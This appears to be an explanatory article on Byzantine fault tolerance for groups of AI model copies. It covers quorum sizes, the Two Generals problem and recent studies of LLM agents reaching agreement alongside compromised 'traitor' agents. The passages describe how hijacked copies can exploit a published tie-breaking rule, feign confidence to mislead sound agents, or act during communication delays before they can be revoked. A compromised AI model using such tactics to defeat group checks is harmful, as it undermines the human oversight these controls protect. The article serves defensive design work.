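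Suppose two of seven copies may be compromised. Those two may never sign, so the group has to act on five signatures. Any two sets of five copies share at least three members (5 + 5 − 7). At least one of those three is sound, and a sound copy won't sign two conflicting decisions, so the group can't approve both "release" and "hold". If three copies may be compromised, the group can wait for only four signatures. Two sets of four may share just one member, and if that copy is compromised, it could sign both decisions.

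### How many compromised copies can seven survive?

Suppose all seven copies compute the fingerprint of the same file, so every sound copy gets the same answer. If a sound supervisor collects the answers, the four sound copies outvote the three compromised ones. The attacker gains nothing by sending conflicting reports to different copies, because only the supervisor counts the votes.

Without a sound supervisor, each copy has to act as commander for its own answer. Once the sound copies agree on what all seven copies answered, each of them adopts the majority answer.

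| Who decides | Signatures | Delay | Compromised copies survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound supervisor | Not needed if it knows who sent each answer | Known limit | 3 |
| The copies themselves | No | Known limit | 2 |
| The copies themselves | Yes | Known limit | 3 |
| The copies themselves | Yes | No known limit | 2 |

Sharing seven answers without signatures takes 1,092 messages (7 × 156). Ordinary software can easily exchange that many fingerprints, but having a model read and write each one would be slow and expensive.

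### Where the guarantee can fail

These bounds don't help once an attacker controls too many copies, and a single attack may hijack all of them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the standard theory assumes a fixed number of faults, whereas one compromised agent can infect others. It concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language models. That conclusion is too broad, because a guarantee still covers any decision that the copies complete while the number of compromised ones is within the bound. But if a group can tolerate two hijacked copies and already has one, it must complete its decision or isolate the hijacked copy before that copy infects two more.

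A vote also requires sound copies to give matching answers. Fingerprints can be checked for an exact match, but seven sound copies that explain a verdict in their own words will write seven different texts. Xu and colleagues tested whether software could distinguish this normal variation from an attack. They represented each text as a direction, with similar texts given similar directions, and measured each text's angle from the centre of the sound agents' texts.

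Half the sound texts were more than 30° from the centre, and a tenth were more than 57° away. The attacks kept the verdict that most sound agents gave but corrupted the reasoning behind it. Their typical angle from the centre was between 33° and 49°, so a filter that excluded them would also have excluded many sound texts. A stricter output format cut the variation among sound agents twentyfold without bringing the attacks closer to the centre, so the attacks stood out.

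Even with fixed answers, compromised copies can manipulate the result if the sound copies disagree. Xu and colleagues found such a case in their own system. Eight sound agents voted 5 to 3 that the evidence for a claim was insufficient, and two compromised agents joined the minority to make a tie. The tie-breaking rule favoured the minority's answer, so the system issued a valid certificate for it. Because the rule was published, the attackers only had to read it to know that a tie would be enough. Requiring a lead of at least one vote solved the problem.

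Agreement also doesn't make an answer true. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless reading, their procedure guarantees only that every computer uses the same reading. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a command to delete the only usable backup. Standard agreement software would carry out that command on every machine.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how a group can approve something harmful even when none of its members are traitors. In its example, several AI reviewers consider whether to give an account permission to change a live system. They all receive the same evidence, follow the voting procedure and sign correctly, but enough of them approve a change that breaks a basic security rule.

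In a group of seven copies with a quorum of five, two compromised copies can get a wrong decision approved if three sound copies make the same mistake. Raising the quorum to six would require four sound copies to make that mistake, but two compromised copies could then block every decision by refusing to sign. He and Yu therefore treat shared mistakes and missing votes as separate risks. They recommend measuring how often reviewers endorse the same wrong decision instead of assuming that different models or prompts will prevent it.

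### What happens when language models try to agree

Experiments show that language models may fail to agree even when none of them is lying. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* by Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), groups of small Qwen3 models had up to 50 rounds to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no stake in which number they chose, but it had to be one that an uncompromised agent had started with. With no compromised agents, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

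Merely mentioning that traitors might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Success fell further when the researchers added real traitors to a group of eight honest agents, mostly because the agents ran out of time; they rarely settled on a wrong value. The traitors had to send the same message to everyone, which made the test easier than the generals' problem.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 sound agents running on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The agents agreed in one of ten trials with two traitors added, and in three of ten with four. Both counts are well below the classical limit on traitors.

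The researchers then added a rule from 1986. If there may be *f* traitors, software discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before an agent sees them. Suppose seven copies propose 0, 20, 21, 21, 22, 23 and 50, and two may be traitors. The rule leaves 21, 21 and 22. With this rule, the agents agreed in all ten trials with either two or four traitors. It still worked when the researchers overestimated the number of traitors. However, the traitors were instructed to push towards the extremes, which the rule removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler traitor could propose values within the normal range.

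The 1982 theory covers participants that follow a particular procedure, but the models in these experiments chose for themselves how to respond to one another, so their failures don't contradict it. It would be safer to have the harness relay messages, discard outliers and count votes, and to ask each model only for its own answer. A copy whose harness an attacker had altered would then count as one of the faulty participants.

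Some results appear to beat the classical bound, which concerns traitors that do as much damage as they can. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report groups of seven that answered every question correctly with six "malicious" members. Those six were weaker models trying to answer normally, and each task had only ten questions, which the researchers had picked because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly.

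Zheng and colleagues' method gives more weight to agents that are more confident in their answers. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested a version that relies on the confidence agents report. They grouped four sound GPT-5.6 Sol agents with three attackers, which sent poor answers and claimed complete confidence. The sound agents had solved every problem in a hard mathematics contest before they saw the others' answers. After six rounds of discussion, a majority vote among them was right only 10% of the time.

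Lee and colleagues proposed a different method, in which each agent judges the others' answers and ignores up to three that it rates lower than its own. The sound agents' majority answer was then right 93.3% of the time, which is much better, but they would have been right even more often if they had ignored all the other agents. Judging an answer is also easier in mathematics than in a repository inspection, where a "clean" report offers little to judge.

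The newest models can still agree on a wrong answer, or find the right one without agreeing. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models with no traitors. In one task, six agents had to work out how many staff a business needed. Each agent held one fact. Two of the facts described the same contract in different units, and another contract had been cancelled. The group's decision was the median of the agents' estimates.

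When agents shared their reasoning, the median was right in 68.3% of runs, but in 30.0% of runs it was right while the agents still disagreed. When they shared only numbers, they agreed on a wrong answer in 15.4% of runs. Groups that shared reasoning agreed on the right answer in all 40 runs with Claude Sonnet, but in only five with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Acting together over an unreliable link

The generals' procedures assume that a participant can tell when a message is missing. This requires a maximum message delay and clocks that nearly match. If messages take at most 10 seconds and clocks differ by at most one second, a copy can stop waiting after 11 seconds, so three rounds take 33 seconds. If a copy is running a probe near Mars, 20 minutes away by radio, three rounds take an hour.

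If messages can be lost, even two uncompromised copies can't be certain of acting together. This is the Two Generals problem. Two armies will win if they attack at the same time, but either will lose if it attacks alone, and the enemy may capture any messenger between them. The first general sends a time for the attack. He doesn't know whether the message arrived, so he waits for a reply. The second general replies, but he doesn't know whether his reply arrived.

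More confirmations can't solve this. Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack. The sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then also attack whether or not he receives it, because otherwise the sender might attack alone. The exchange would therefore work without the last message. Repeating the argument removes every message, which leaves the generals with no way to agree on a time.

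Copies can still make failure unlikely by repeating messages. If each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, sending it six times reduces the chance that none arrives to one in a million. Repetition doesn't help if an attacker cuts the link, because then all six are lost. It is better to choose actions that do no harm if two distant copies take them at different times or only one acts. For example, the copy that publishes a new version of a program could keep the old one running until customers have moved.

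### What a distant copy's report can't tell

A report always describes the past. If the copy near Mars sends "all is well", the supervisor learns only that the copy sent this message 20 minutes ago. An attacker may have hijacked the copy since. Any evidence of the hijacking takes 20 minutes to reach the supervisor, and an order revoking the copy's permissions takes another 20 minutes to arrive, so the attacker has at least 40 minutes to act.

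A copy is more likely to have been compromised the longer it is out of contact. If an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising it each day, there is about a 26% chance that it is compromised after 30 days of silence. Regular "all is well" messages would show that something was still running, but a compromised copy could send them too.

Copies may also drop out partway through a decision. Gao ran the staffing experiments with members that left, joined late or restarted, using each combination of model and problem once. Groups whose membership didn't change agreed on the right answer in 43 of 48 runs. When a member left without notice, the others succeeded in 41 of 48 runs if the departed member had been explaining its reasoning, but in only 20 if it had been sending only numbers. A copy that may lose contact should therefore report its evidence as it goes.

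Delay can also lead to mistakes even when every copy is sound. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two workers that share permission to make two payments, one each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. The software in charge assumes that A has stopped running and returns its unused permission to the shared budget. B uses it to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments with permission for two.

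Zhu and Wang's solution is to treat the money as spent until there is proof of what happened, however long that takes. They also show that a copy can safely spend while out of contact only if it has its own share of the budget, which nobody else can use. Suppose two groups of copies lose contact and either may spend the last $100. Neither can tell whether the other has already spent it, so together they may overspend. The copies therefore have to wait until they can communicate again before moving money from one share to another.

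### Command, autonomy or a quorum

These limits leave three main ways to organize a group of copies.

| Arrangement | When copies can act | What compromised copies can do | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central command | When they can reach the supervisor | A compromised supervisor can misdirect them all | Changing work over a fast link |
| Local autonomy within fixed limits | At any time, until they reach their limits | Each can use up its own limit | Urgent or reversible actions |
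| A quorum of five out of seven | When five can exchange messages and agree | Two can't approve or block a decision by themselves | Actions that are hard to undo |

Central command is the simplest arrangement and gives the best result when the supervisor is uncompromised, since it can tolerate three compromised copies on a task with a definite answer. But it depends entirely on the supervisor and the link to it.

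Fixed limits on each copy cap the damage even if one attack hijacks every copy. If each of the seven copies may spend $1,000, the attacker can spend at most $7,000. Software outside the copies has to enforce the limits, and Zhu and Wang's guarantees assume that this software is sound. Some actions are also hard to limit this way. For example, publishing a seriously flawed program once may be enough to cause the damage.

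Requiring five of seven copies to approve an action protects better against a few compromised copies, but it can prevent them from acting at all. If a broken link splits the copies into groups of four and three, neither group can approve anything until the link is restored. This delay is acceptable for a software release, but not for shutting down an overheating machine.

A group can set different rules for different actions. In the release example, any copy could pause a program by itself for up to an hour, three times a day. Publishing a program would need five signatures and the outside approval that the harness requires. A hijacked copy could keep a sound program offline for up to three hours a day, but it couldn't publish a flawed one by itself.
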